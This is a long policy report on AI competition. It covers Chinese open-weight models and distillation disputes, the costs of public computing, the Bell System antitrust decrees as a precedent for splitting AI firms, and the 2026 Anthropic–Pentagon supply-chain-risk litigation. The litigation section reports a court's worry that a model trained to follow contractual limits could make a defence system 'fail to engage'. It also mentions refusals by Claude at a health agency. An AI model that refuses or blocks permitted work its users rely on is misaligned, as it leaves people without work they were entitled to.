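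Uren finds the committees vague about the danger to the companies themselves. They warn that ordinary tests might miss security problems in Chinese models, which is true of any AI model and hard to disprove. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, quotes Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert who expects companies to ignore security whenever a product is cheap. DoorDash, however, said that it treats all output from the model it uses as untrusted, checks that nobody has altered the files, and uses several overlapping safeguards. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't show how other companies behave.

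### The dispute over distillation

The committees say federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which hide where requests come from, to collect answers from American models and train their own models on them. The committees argue that much of China's apparent progress depends on this practice, known as distillation.

The public case against K3 is weaker. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the White House's science director, Michael Kratsios, said on 22 July that Moonshot "may have" run a covert platform for large-scale distillation and that it had trained models on chips it was not allowed to obtain. GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reports that Moonshot denied distilling American models and that several AI researchers doubted the accusation was technically plausible. Moonshot claims that two changes to K3's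 design made training about 2.5 times as efficient as for Kimi K2.

Moonshot unveiled K3 about five weeks after Fable 5 went on sale, and Fable was unavailable for roughly half of that time. Fable is therefore very unlikely to have been a major source for K3, although older American models could have been. Distillation and better design could both have contributed, and outsiders cannot tell how much each did.

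How much of China's progress comes from distillation matters for policy. If most of it does, American companies could lengthen China's lag by admitting fewer customers and watching them more closely, because a developer that mainly copies a model will find it hard to overtake it. These restrictions would also burden legitimate users, for almost no gain if distillation explains little of the progress.

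American developers also use distillation. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* describes Western laboratories using Chinese models as teachers and as sources of training data. The House committees want American open-weight projects to have "lawful access" to leading American models for training. They therefore object more to fraud and to who benefits than to the technique itself. A broad ban on training with another model's outputs would hurt the small American developers the committees hope to help.

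### Chips, clouds and Chinese suppliers

Publishing weights spares users the cost of training, but they still need machines to run the model. K3's parameters take up 2,800 gigabytes at 8 bits each. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of K3 needs at least 35 of them, or 18 if the user compresses each parameter to 4 bits. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, 35 chips cost about $1 million. A university or a medium-sized company could afford to buy or rent them, but a household could not.

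One copy of a model can serve many people, and companies with modest needs can choose smaller models. Airbnb's 80,000 conversations a day average fewer than one a second. Serving a whole country takes much more computing capacity. *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Releasing the weights let other companies run the model on their own chips.

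According to GZERO Media, Chinese developers publish their weights partly because American chip controls left them short of computing power, and open release brings in outside developers who improve the models and make them run better. If so, controls meant to preserve the American lead have also helped make strong models widely available.

Open weights therefore weaken the developers of closed models more than they weaken the owners of chips and data centres. Customers can choose among many hosts for K3, which should keep prices low. But most hosts will need Nvidia chips, and many will rent from large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Thorbecke expects open models to redistribute AI revenue towards such companies rather than reduce it.

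Open models also come increasingly from China. Sequoia Capital cites a report by the ATOM Project, an American campaign for open models, which found that the share of newly adapted open models based on Alibaba's Qwen rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. The figure counts adaptations rather than how much people used them, but it still shows heavy dependence on one company. Sarvam, a laboratory that India backed to build a national model, drew criticism in November for reselling DeepSeek's.

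*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares the strategy of giving away weights and selling the products around them to Huawei's strategy in telecommunications. An Indian or Brazilian company that uses Alibaba's Qwen gains independence from American suppliers, and Alibaba cannot switch off the company's existing copy. But the company's engineers learn Alibaba's tools, and its products rely on Alibaba's next release. If Beijing stopped foreign releases, the company would keep a model that slowly became obsolete. This gives Beijing much weaker control over the company than Washington had over Fable's users in June.

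### The Open Weights letter and its opponents

The second letter of July, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories at first, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. By August, more than 200 organisations had signed the version Microsoft (2026) posted, including Google, Amazon, OpenAI, SpaceX and DoorDash. Anthropic had signed neither letter. The signatories ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to use narrow rules to deal with unlawful copying.

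The signatories accept that a developer loses control once it releases the weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They answer that defenders need models as strong as attackers have. They add that closed models are risky too, since people can steal or misuse them and they may fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. If a few companies hold all the advanced models, each becomes a single point of failure. The June shutdown is a good example, though the signatories do not mention it.

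They also compare open weights with open-source software, which runs much of the internet, but the comparison is only partly right. A programmer can read source code and find the faulty line, but a model's weights are trillions of numbers that nobody can read that way. Outsiders can usefully test the model and study its internal workings, but most developers of open-weight models do not publish their training data. When volunteers repair open-source software, many users receive the new version automatically, whereas a person misusing an old model has no reason to install a safer one.

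Many signatories would profit. Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run models, and the cloud companies earn money from hosting them. This explains why firms that dominate one part of the AI industry favour competition in another, though it does not refute their arguments. The letter never mentions China, the source of the models that officials wanted to restrict. The startups were more direct and asked for continued access to foreign models.

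Dean Ball, now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, which signed the letter, made the opposing case. He was surprised that Beijing allowed the release of such strong models, given the risks. He also warned of "AI communism", arguing that free models would deter investment in AI. News Anyway reports that he suggested creating regulatory risk around Chinese models, for example through a Federal Reserve bulletin about possible hidden flaws, so that banks and other regulated companies would avoid the models. He later said this was a prediction, not a recommendation, and that he supports open models until they become too dangerous.

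David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, called the idea of using regulatory uncertainty in this way "completely unacceptable". He accused OpenAI and Anthropic, which he called a duopoly, of wanting the government to remove their open-source competitors. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) makes a milder version of the argument, warning that rules penalising open models would favour closed ones and leave other countries to lead in open models.

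Ball's point about investment deserves more attention than the slogan because competition from open models could narrow the gap between developers and users while also reducing the number of frontier developers. Cheap open models reduce what the leading companies can charge, which weakens their position. But if profits fell far enough, fewer companies could afford to train a frontier model, and those left might be the ones with other income, such as Google, or with state support. There is no evidence so far that investment has fallen for this reason.

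Vague official warnings would be an especially poor policy tool. They would hardly affect criminals, but a bank with a cautious legal department might give up a model that it runs safely on its own servers. Kulp notes that open-weight models are more popular in highly regulated industries than elsewhere, so the warnings would affect some of the models' most committed legitimate users.

### Publicly funded computing

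Governments can also spread access by paying for chips. The Open Weights letter calls for more computing power for startups and researchers, as well as shared data and testing tools. The House committees recommend a "national American open-weight initiative" with public computing power, so that companies have a domestic alternative to Chinese models.

The ATOM Project estimates that leading in open models would take several clusters of at least 10,000 H100-level chips. At the $30,000 per chip assumed above, the chips for one cluster would cost $300 million. Chips for five clusters would cost $1.5 billion, less than a third of the $5 billion programme to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment. These chip costs exclude networks, buildings and staff. Each cluster would draw about 14 megawatts, a fraction of what the largest training sites use, and its electricity would cost around $10 million a year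 at $80 per megawatt-hour. The chips would need replacing within several years to keep up.

The money can build a competitive model or help many researchers, but the same chips cannot do both at once. If 500 research groups divided a cluster of 10,000 chips equally, each would get 20, too few to hold one copy of K3 at 8 bits. If they took turns instead, each could use the whole cluster for about 17 hours a year. That is enough time for experiments on how models behave, but not for training a leading model. The ATOM Project therefore argues for a few concentrated efforts rather than many small ones.

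A few concentrated efforts would give their managers, or the officials who choose them, considerable power over what the public model is like. Publishing the weights would limit that power, since anyone who disliked the model could change it, but would also create the same risk of misuse as K3. A public programme could instead keep its strongest model on its own servers and give vetted researchers access. That would preserve control, but companies that want to run a model privately would be left with the Chinese models.

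Public computing has one clear advantage over restrictions, which is that its cost is spread across taxpayers and appears in a budget that legislators can debate. A ban on Chinese models would impose a less visible cost on the companies that use them. But funding an alternative does not guarantee that anyone will adopt it. Airbnb and DoorDash chose models on price and performance, and a public model that was worse or more expensive than Qwen would have few users.

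### Limits that can still work after release

Once people around the world have copied a model's weights, no court can retrieve them all. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risk, but only at the right chokepoints. Other laws also depend on where they are applied, and work best on organisations that officials can identify and that have something to lose.

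| Limit | Whom it binds | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on DeepSeek in federal civilian systems | Government agencies | Ordered; made public in October |
| Ban on all Chinese models in federal systems and contract work | Agencies and contractors | Recommended by the House committees |
| Removal from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure | Operators of such infrastructure | Recommended by the House committees |
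| "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product | Software suppliers | Recommended by the House committees |
| Public disclosure of the use of Chinese models | US companies | Under discussion in the administration |
| Putting more Chinese developers on the Entity List | Companies that supply them | Under consideration in July |

Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* adds that the committees want to stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for such models. These limits can reduce American dependence on Chinese developers, but none of them would have stopped the attacker in South Korea.

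The Entity List restricts what suppliers may send to a listed company without a licence, but it does not by itself forbid people to use weights the company has already published. Zhipu was on the list when it released the model that alarmed the committees. Listing Moonshot might make its next model harder to train by cutting it off from American technology, and might deter American companies from dealing with it, but K3 would remain available.

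A general ban on Chinese models would have a similar weakness. Thorbecke points out that developers elsewhere would go on using them, so the hacking risk would remain while American researchers fell behind. Encryption limits in the 1990s likewise could not stop the use of programs that people had already copied abroad. A ban would also strengthen the companies that sell closed American models by removing the cheapest alternative.

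Disclosure is the mildest option in the table. Cursor's customers would have learned about Kimi K2.5, and Anysphere could still have used it. Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk* reports that the administration sees public disclosure as a way to discourage the use of Chinese models without angering industry or Beijing. A bill of materials that covered models from every country would serve customers better, because they could trace a known fault in any model. Small suppliers would find it harder to compile than large suppliers would, especially when they build on components whose makers do not reveal their own sources.

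The most reliable time to limit an open-weight model is before its release. The US government could require American developers to submit models for testing first, but it has no such authority over a company in Beijing. The models that currently dominate open release are Chinese, so the decision to limit them belongs to the Chinese government. If it stopped releases, dangerous capabilities would spread more slowly, but companies such as Airbnb might never get a successor to the models they use.

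## The Bell System decrees of 1956 and 1984 and proposals to split AI companies

Moonshot chose to publish K3's weights, but a government can force a dominant company to share its technology, or break the company up. The United States did both to its telephone monopoly, the Bell System. In 1956 it made the company license its patents free of charge, and in 1984 it split off the local telephone networks. Economists have since measured how each step affected invention.

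### The free patents of 1956

The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) ran the Bell System. In 1956 its operating companies controlled 85% of US facilities for local calls and 98% of facilities for long-distance calls. They bought their equipment from Western Electric, an AT&T subsidiary that made over 90% of US telephone equipment. Western Electric's products drew on research at Bell Labs, another subsidiary, where scientists had invented the transistor.

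In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and divide it into three competing companies. The consent decree that settled the case in January 1956 left the Bell System whole but required Bell to license its 7,820 existing patents free to almost anyone who asked. Licensees had previously paid between 1% and 6% of a product's net price. Bell could charge reasonable fees for later patents. The decree also barred it from any business except telecommunications.

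Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, found that the decree led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. In their 2017 working paper, they used citations to measure follow-on invention, because a new patent had to cite any Bell patent it built on, even when the licence was free. They compared 4,533 older Bell patents with about 70,000 others matched by year, technical field and number of citations before 1949.

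Until 1954 other companies cited both groups at about the same rate. From 1955 to 1960 each Bell patent received an average of 0.020 more citations a year than the 0.115 it would otherwise have received, an increase of 17%. The rise began before the decree because Bell had offered to license its patents in 1954. General Electric and three other companies already had patent agreements with Bell, so the decree changed nothing for them, and they did not cite Bell's patents more often. This suggests that the free licences caused the increase, not a general surge of interest in Bell's fields.

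Young, small companies and individual inventors gained the most. Their citations rose by 32%, compared with 6% for everyone else. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) puts the value of the additional patents at up to $5.8 billion. This figure is an upper limit because it assumes that nobody would have made these inventions without the free licences.

### Why telephony did not change

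About 42% of the licensed patents mainly concerned telephones and telegraphs, the industry the lawsuit was about, and Watzinger and colleagues found no increase in follow-on invention there. A rival could now use Bell's technology to make telephones but had almost nobody to sell them to, because Bell's operating companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect other manufacturers' telephones. Bell did not have this control over customers in other industries.

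The 1956 decree did Bell little harm. The company built on its own patents slightly less often, but its research spending kept pace with its revenue. Bell had little reason to cut research because regulators set telephone prices to give it a fixed return on its investment. It did shift more of that research towards telecommunications. From early 1955, its pending patents took unusually long to be published, apparently because Bell could still charge royalties on any patent published after the decree.

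A free licence may also matter less than knowing how to use the invention. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger studied the spread of the transistor in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*. AT&T began to license the transistor in 1952 and held symposia to teach other companies about it. Its use then spread much faster, and a later cut in royalties made no further difference.

### The break-up of 1984

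In 1974 the Justice Department sued again, accusing Bell's local companies of refusing to connect competitors' equipment and long-distance services. On 8 January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up those companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Restructuring the U.S. Domestic Telephone Industry* (1984), a judge gave final approval in August 1983, and on 1 January 1984 the 22 local companies became seven regional ones. The regional companies had to offer every long-distance company equal access to their networks and could not manufacture equipment. AT&T kept its long-distance business, Western Electric and Bell Labs.

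This time rival manufacturers did find customers. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, report that Western Electric's share of the Bell companies' equipment purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986. Over roughly the same period the number of US telephone equipment manufacturers grew from 259 to 403.

Watzinger and Schnitzer measured the effect on invention by comparing technologies in which Bell had been active with closely related ones in which it had not. Patenting by US inventors followed similar trends in both groups until 1982. Over the next eight years, it was 19% higher in the Bell group than expected from the comparison group, or about 1,065 extra patents a year. The 95% confidence interval is 7% to 31%, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

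Companies may also have filed more patents without inventing more, because the United States changed its patent system in the early 1980s. But research spending at telecommunications companies outside the Bell System rose from about 4% of sales to 6%. The increase in patents is still 16% when software and data patents, which new rules had encouraged, are left out. It remains possible that engineers moved into telecommunications from the related fields used for comparison, which the method would count as extra invention.

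Before the break-up, regulators had spent decades trying to open Bell's markets with rules about its conduct. Watzinger and Schnitzer conclude that the break-up increased innovation beyond what those rules had achieved. They found a similar rise, about 15%, in oil-related patents after the government broke up Standard Oil in 1911. But their 2023 ProMarket summary, *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T*, warns that a break-up can be enormously expensive and makes sense only if cheaper measures cannot bring the same benefits.

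Before the 1984 break-up, long-distance charges helped cover the cost of local service. Afterwards, local bills rose and long-distance prices fell, so households that made few long-distance calls could end up paying more. The break-up also left local monopolies in place, because each regional company kept its network. Later mergers combined most of the seven regional companies into two, today's AT&T and Verizon.

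### Bell Labs afterwards

Many people feared that the break-up would ruin Bell Labs. To estimate how many patents Bell would have filed if it had stayed whole, Watzinger and Schnitzer combined the patent records of IBM, Kodak and General Electric, weighted to match Bell's record up to 1981. Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this mixture predicted, a drop equal to 24% of Bell's earlier average. For patents among the most cited tenth in their field, they used a separate mixture, mainly of five companies including General Motors and DuPont. Bell's successors filed about 16 more of these patents a year than that mixture predicted. Both results are less reliable than those for the whole industry because they depend on how well a few other companies represent Bell.

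AT&T's research budget grew from about $2 billion a year at the break-up to $2.7 billion in 1988, and about 10% of Bell Labs' budget still went to basic research. Watzinger and Schnitzer also count four Nobel Prizes for work done at the Labs between 1982 and 1990, but some of that work came before the break-up, including the discovery of the fractional quantum Hall effect, published in 1982.

The study ends in 1990, before the largest changes. In 1996 AT&T spun off its equipment business and most of Bell Labs as Lucent. Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and Nokia bought the combined company in 2016. The Labs' basic research shrank considerably over this period, partly because of the telecommunications slump after 2000. But the break-up had also removed the regulated monopoly whose customers paid for research with no obvious product, and patent counts from the 1980s could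 not measure that loss.

### One network for national defence

The Defense Department supported Bell in both lawsuits. In the 1950s the department relied on Bell Labs for military research, and Bell ran the Sandia laboratories, which developed nuclear weapons. With the department's help, Bell got the first lawsuit put on hold during the Korean War. Watzinger and colleagues quote the defence secretary's warning that separating Western Electric from Bell would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". A congressional committee later partly blamed this lobbying for the decision not to break up Bell.

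In the second lawsuit, the Defense Department was concerned about the network itself. AT&T carried roughly 80% of US telecommunications and managed its network from end to end, so officials could turn to one organisation in an emergency. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co* (1981) describes a study by the department that found that separating local from long-distance service would cause substantial harm. The department said it needed Bell as "a regulated ... monopoly" that planned and operated the network nationwide.

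Coordination between companies replaced that arrangement. The settlement required the regional companies to maintain a single point of contact for national security and emergencies. In 1984 the government opened a centre where officials and telephone company staff jointly planned how to restore service in a crisis.

The department could still buy an integrated network, but now under contract. *Evolution Planning for a Large Integrated Network* (1988) describes one that AT&T ran for the department, with 15 switching sites and about 6,200 access lines for voice, data and video.

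No reliable total exists for the cost of the 1984 break-up. In 1996 AT&T claimed that its sole-source contract for a Defense Department network had saved $1.5 billion. *Is AT&T's sole-source DCTN song, to a tune of $1.5b saved, valid?* (Route Fifty, 1996) questioned that figure and called for the department to divide its next network into about a dozen contracts. A company's estimate of the savings from its own exclusive contract is poor evidence, but the dispute shows that the case for a single supplier was still being argued more than a decade after the break-up.

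A government that depends on one AI developer for cyber defence or intelligence would have the same reason to protect that developer from a break-up.

### What splitting an AI developer would cost

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) identifies large economies of scale in AI, which may lead to more concentration. Training a model costs the same whether ten people use it or ten million. The average cost per customer is F/n + c, where F is the cost of training, n is the number of customers and c is the cost of serving each one. Suppose, with invented figures, that training costs $6 billion and the developer has 60 million customers, so training costs $100 per customer. If officials split the developer into three equal companies and each trains its own next model at the same price, training costs $300 per customer. Together the three spend $12 billion more on training than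 one company would have.

A split need not waste what the developer has already spent, because each successor can take a copy of the weights. The chips, however, must be divided. If 90,000 chips become three clusters of 30,000, each successor must either train a smaller model or take about three times as long. Research staff would also have to choose between the companies, and the successors would repeat many of the same experiments.

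These economies of scale had not produced a monopoly when Korinek and Vipra wrote. In September 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead, but by November 2024 sixteen developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 in a popular ranking. Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. OpenAI cut its price per unit of output by 92% in less than 20 months.

The case for breaking up AI companies is weaker than it was for Bell, because AI customers could already switch providers. Competition was also so intense that prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Splitting companies could therefore leave fewer that can afford to train a frontier model, as could competition from cheap open models.

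A split would also change which company leads. If the largest developer has 100,000 chips and its nearest rival has 80,000, splitting the largest in half puts the rival in front. The new leader would be weaker than the old one, but the main effect might be to give the lead to a competitor that the court had not examined, perhaps in another country.

### Separating developers from cloud companies

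The closest parallel to 1984 would be separating AI developers from the companies that own the data centres. Korinek and Vipra expect AI developers to have growing incentives to combine with suppliers of chips and data, and with companies that sell consumer products using AI, according to *AI monopolies*, Economic Policy's summary of their study. Google already develops models, designs chips and runs data centres. Microsoft had invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI by late 2024.

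A cloud company with its own models could charge rival developers more or make them wait for chips, much as Bell's local companies refused to connect competitors. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) warns that preferential access, bundling and opaque prices are hard to observe. There is less evidence that cloud companies refuse to serve rivals than there was against Bell. Anthropic, for example, rents computing power from Google and Amazon, although both develop competing models.

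Brookings also argues that customers find it hard to leave. It cites research finding that closed models had about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, even though open models often cost less. The large share of open-weight models in OpenRouter's American traffic suggests that at least some customers can switch quite easily.

Separation would remove a cloud company's reason to favour its own developer. It would also cut the developer off from advertising and cloud profits, which can pay for training that investors might consider too risky. Engineers who design chips and models together would have to work for separate companies under a contract. Watzinger and Schnitzer list similar worries about separating Bell Labs from the people who ran the local networks, but find that other companies' inventions more than made up for Bell's decline. Whether that would happen in AI depends on how many capable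 developers are held back by a lack of fair access to chips.

Equal-access rules without separation would be cheaper, but a regulator would have to detect hidden favours. Bell resisted such rules for a long time, so they may not be enough against a determined company.

### What forced sharing would cost

A government could instead make developers share their models. The 1956 decree suggests that this would help most where the developer does not control how products reach customers. A small company that makes hospital software could build on a shared model and sell directly to hospitals. A company offering a rival general assistant would gain less if the leading developers also owned the phones, browsers and office programs through which people use assistants.

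Model weights are in some ways easier to use than patents. A company that receives them can run the model immediately, whereas transistor manufacturers had to be taught how to make transistors. But recipients, like users of open-weight models, would still depend on the developer for improvements unless the order to share the weights also covered the developer's methods and training data.

Forcing a developer to share its model weights with competitors would create a much greater security risk than sharing patents, which anyone may read, because each recipient would hold another copy that could be stolen. If ten companies held the same weights and each had an independent 2% chance of losing them to theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. Officials could lower the risk by letting the developer keep the weights but requiring it to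 rent out access to the model on fair terms. The developer could then keep its safeguards in place, but it could also still monitor its competitors and cut them off. Forcing the developer to release the weights to everyone would carry the same risks as a voluntary release.

Forced sharing could also give developers less reason to train new models. Bell kept investing partly because its return was guaranteed, and no AI developer has such a guarantee. The 1956 decree made only existing patents free, so a similar order might make older models free and allow a fee for newer ones. Developers would still have a reason to delay, as Bell did, for example by using a new model internally until a cut-off date had passed. The public would then know less about the strongest systems, and the developer's private lead would grow.

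### One project or several

Some proposals would instead merge Western developers into a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares such a project with several competing ones.

| Issue | In favour of one project | In favour of several |
|---|---|---|
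| Racing within the West | No rival companies to beat | Rules can restrain a race, and companies may also compete on safety |
| Racing with China | Pooled chips might lengthen the US lead and leave time to pause | China might also merge its projects, and one large project might be slow and less inventive |
| Theft of weights | Fewer security systems to defend, with government help | Each is a less tempting target, and officials can demand strong security from all |
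| Concentrated power | Officials could build in checks and broad access | Rivals can expose misconduct and need to sell their best models |

The strongest argument against splitting companies is that it could intensify racing. A developer that fears losing its lead may shorten safety tests, and more competitors increase that fear. Supporters of a single project add that every extra project is another chance for someone to build a dangerous system by mistake. Forethought answers that competition also encourages companies to examine each other's systems and publish safety research, and that teams inside one project may also race. It does not know which effect is larger.

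The effect on theft is also uncertain. If three projects each have a 2% chance of having their weights stolen in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 5.9%. A single project would be safer only if its risk stayed below 5.9%. It could afford better protection, but its weights would be more valuable and foreign intelligence services would try harder to steal them. Forethought thinks that merging is more likely to keep weights from ordinary criminals than from China.

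The effect on power is clearer. A single project would escape checks by outside experts. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker ones. It would work more closely with the government, so the two would no longer be separate centres of power that might check each other. Its founders could promise to let many companies adapt and sell its models, but its leaders could later reverse that policy, whereas a company with rivals has to keep selling to survive.

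Forethought tentatively concludes that merging AI developers would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though it calls the question very unclear. Even if that is right, it does not follow that governments should split existing developers. Going from one project to two creates a check where there was none, but going from five to six adds much less, while still duplicating costs and adding another competitor to the race.

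An international AGI project might reduce the danger of one government controlling everything. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which is presented as unfinished work, examines how desirable such a project would be and what form it might take. The participating governments would have to agree on who could use the resulting model, and they could still jointly exclude everyone else.

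### Competition cases and proposals in 2026

The US cases that have come closest to breaking up AI developers concern the companies' older businesses. In the Justice Department's case over Google's search monopoly, a judge refused in September 2025 to make the company sell its Chrome browser. He instead ordered it to share some search data with competitors and banned exclusive distribution contracts, including for its Gemini AI app. Google appealed in January 2026. The Federal Trade Commission sought to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp, but lost in November 2025 and appealed in January 2026.

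In December 2025, the European Commission began investigating whether Meta's rules for WhatsApp unfairly exclude competing AI assistants. That case is about access to customers, the problem the 1956 decree left unsolved. None of the three cases began as an attempt to separate an AI developer from its data centres.

Brookings proposes access rules instead of a break-up. Competitors would get non-discriminatory access to data and computing power, and customers could move their data and connect different companies' systems. The European Union's Digital Markets Act already imposes some such duties on large online platforms.

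The Google order may provide the best early evidence on forced sharing in AI. Companies that receive Google's search data could use it to improve AI assistants that answer questions from the web. But Google keeps Chrome and Android, so these companies may find it harder to get customers than technology, as telephone manufacturers did after 1956.

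## Limits on what governments and company insiders may do with AI

A rule on use restricts only what the holder of AI capability may do with it, while breaking up a developer or forcing it to share its models changes who holds that capability. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two such rules from its terms for the US military, and the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk in response. Similar rules can bind people inside an AI company, who often have access to stronger models than anyone else.

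### What Anthropic and the Pentagon wanted

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that military users had looser terms than ordinary customers. The terms allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. In July 2025 the defence department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with both limits in place.

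That autumn the department asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible. The department held that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits on military use.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the label is meant for companies that endanger national security, while using the act would have implied that Anthropic was essential.

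Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving departments that already relied on it up to six months to do so. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In early March he issued formal designations under two laws.

### What the dispute cost

The Defense Department gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a CNBC report that the military still used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. In November Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the Pentagon no longer used it for "war activities". But the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, had reportedly begun using Anthropic's Mythos model in April. Outsiders cannot compare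 Claude with its replacements in classified work, so they cannot tell how much the military lost.

Contractors had to work out what the ban covered. Their trade associations told the California court that companies were losing contracts and having to re-engineer products. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defence agency. The government later described the ban much more narrowly. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, its lawyers said that the designation before the California court did not stop contractors from using Claude on non-military work, or even as a general tool for writing software for a national security system. But a cautious company that had read only Hegseth's announcement would already have stopped using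 Claude, much as Anthropic blocked too many people in June.

Anthropic expected to lose 50% to 100% of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of total revenue in 2026, if all the measures stood. It made that estimate for a lawsuit, and a court suspended some of the measures within weeks. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian news report, says the company raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November. Investors evidently did not expect the dispute to ruin it. A smaller supplier with mostly military customers might not have survived the same treatment, so the ability to refuse the Pentagon may be limited mainly to large companies.

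### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because each designation rested on a different law. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March and ruled most of them unlawful on 27 August. On 8 April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. The judges reasoned that one company's financial losses mattered less than the risk of courts managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The same judges upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026).

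| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the code on the armed forces | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Danger in the law's wording | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | Someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Anthropic's influence over the model | None once the military has installed it | Enough, because Anthropic trains it beforehand |
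| Reason for the designation | Punishment for public criticism | Refusal of an essential contract term |
| Result | Unlawful | Upheld |

The government first claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, but it dropped that claim. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the D.C. Circuit majority relied instead on the concern that Anthropic might train a model to follow its contractual limits, so that a defence system could "fail to engage".

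That worry is reasonable, since tests before installation can miss rare behaviour. But the government conceded in the California case that Claude is technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Anthropic differed in its willingness to refuse, and there is little evidence that it had acted on this inside military systems. The refusals described in the case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

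Lin found retaliation partly because of the timing. Hegseth acted the day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly rejected the demand, and the memo justifying the designation cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The Washington majority instead saw a contract dispute. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found the department had not acted because of the company's support for AI regulation.

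Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had written the law against threats such as foreign sabotage, not against an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, asks whether a logistics company that refused to send staff into a war zone without protection could now also be labeled a supply chain risk.

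Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Samuel Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by early December, so the designation remained in force. Contractors may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products in government work, report that use, and stop it if the department tells them to.

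### Who should decide on military use?

The first argument for the government is that voters can remove a president and members of Congress, but not the head of an AI company. A supplier that can veto military operations also holds concentrated AI power, and another supplier might set limits that most people dislike, such as refusing to help defend an ally. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, adds that armed forces cannot rely on a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses when they plan. Michael told the court that Anthropic had proposed in December 2025 that officials call the company in real time to request an exception to its limits. If so, an urgent operation might have had to wait for the company's response.

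In reply, Anthropic acknowledged that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. It claimed only the right not to supply a tool for two purposes, and it offered to help the department move to another vendor. "All lawful uses" is a weaker limit than it sounds, because the executive usually decides first what is lawful and may do so in secret. Forethought's argument about soldiers who can refuse orders also applies to suppliers once AI does the soldiers' work.

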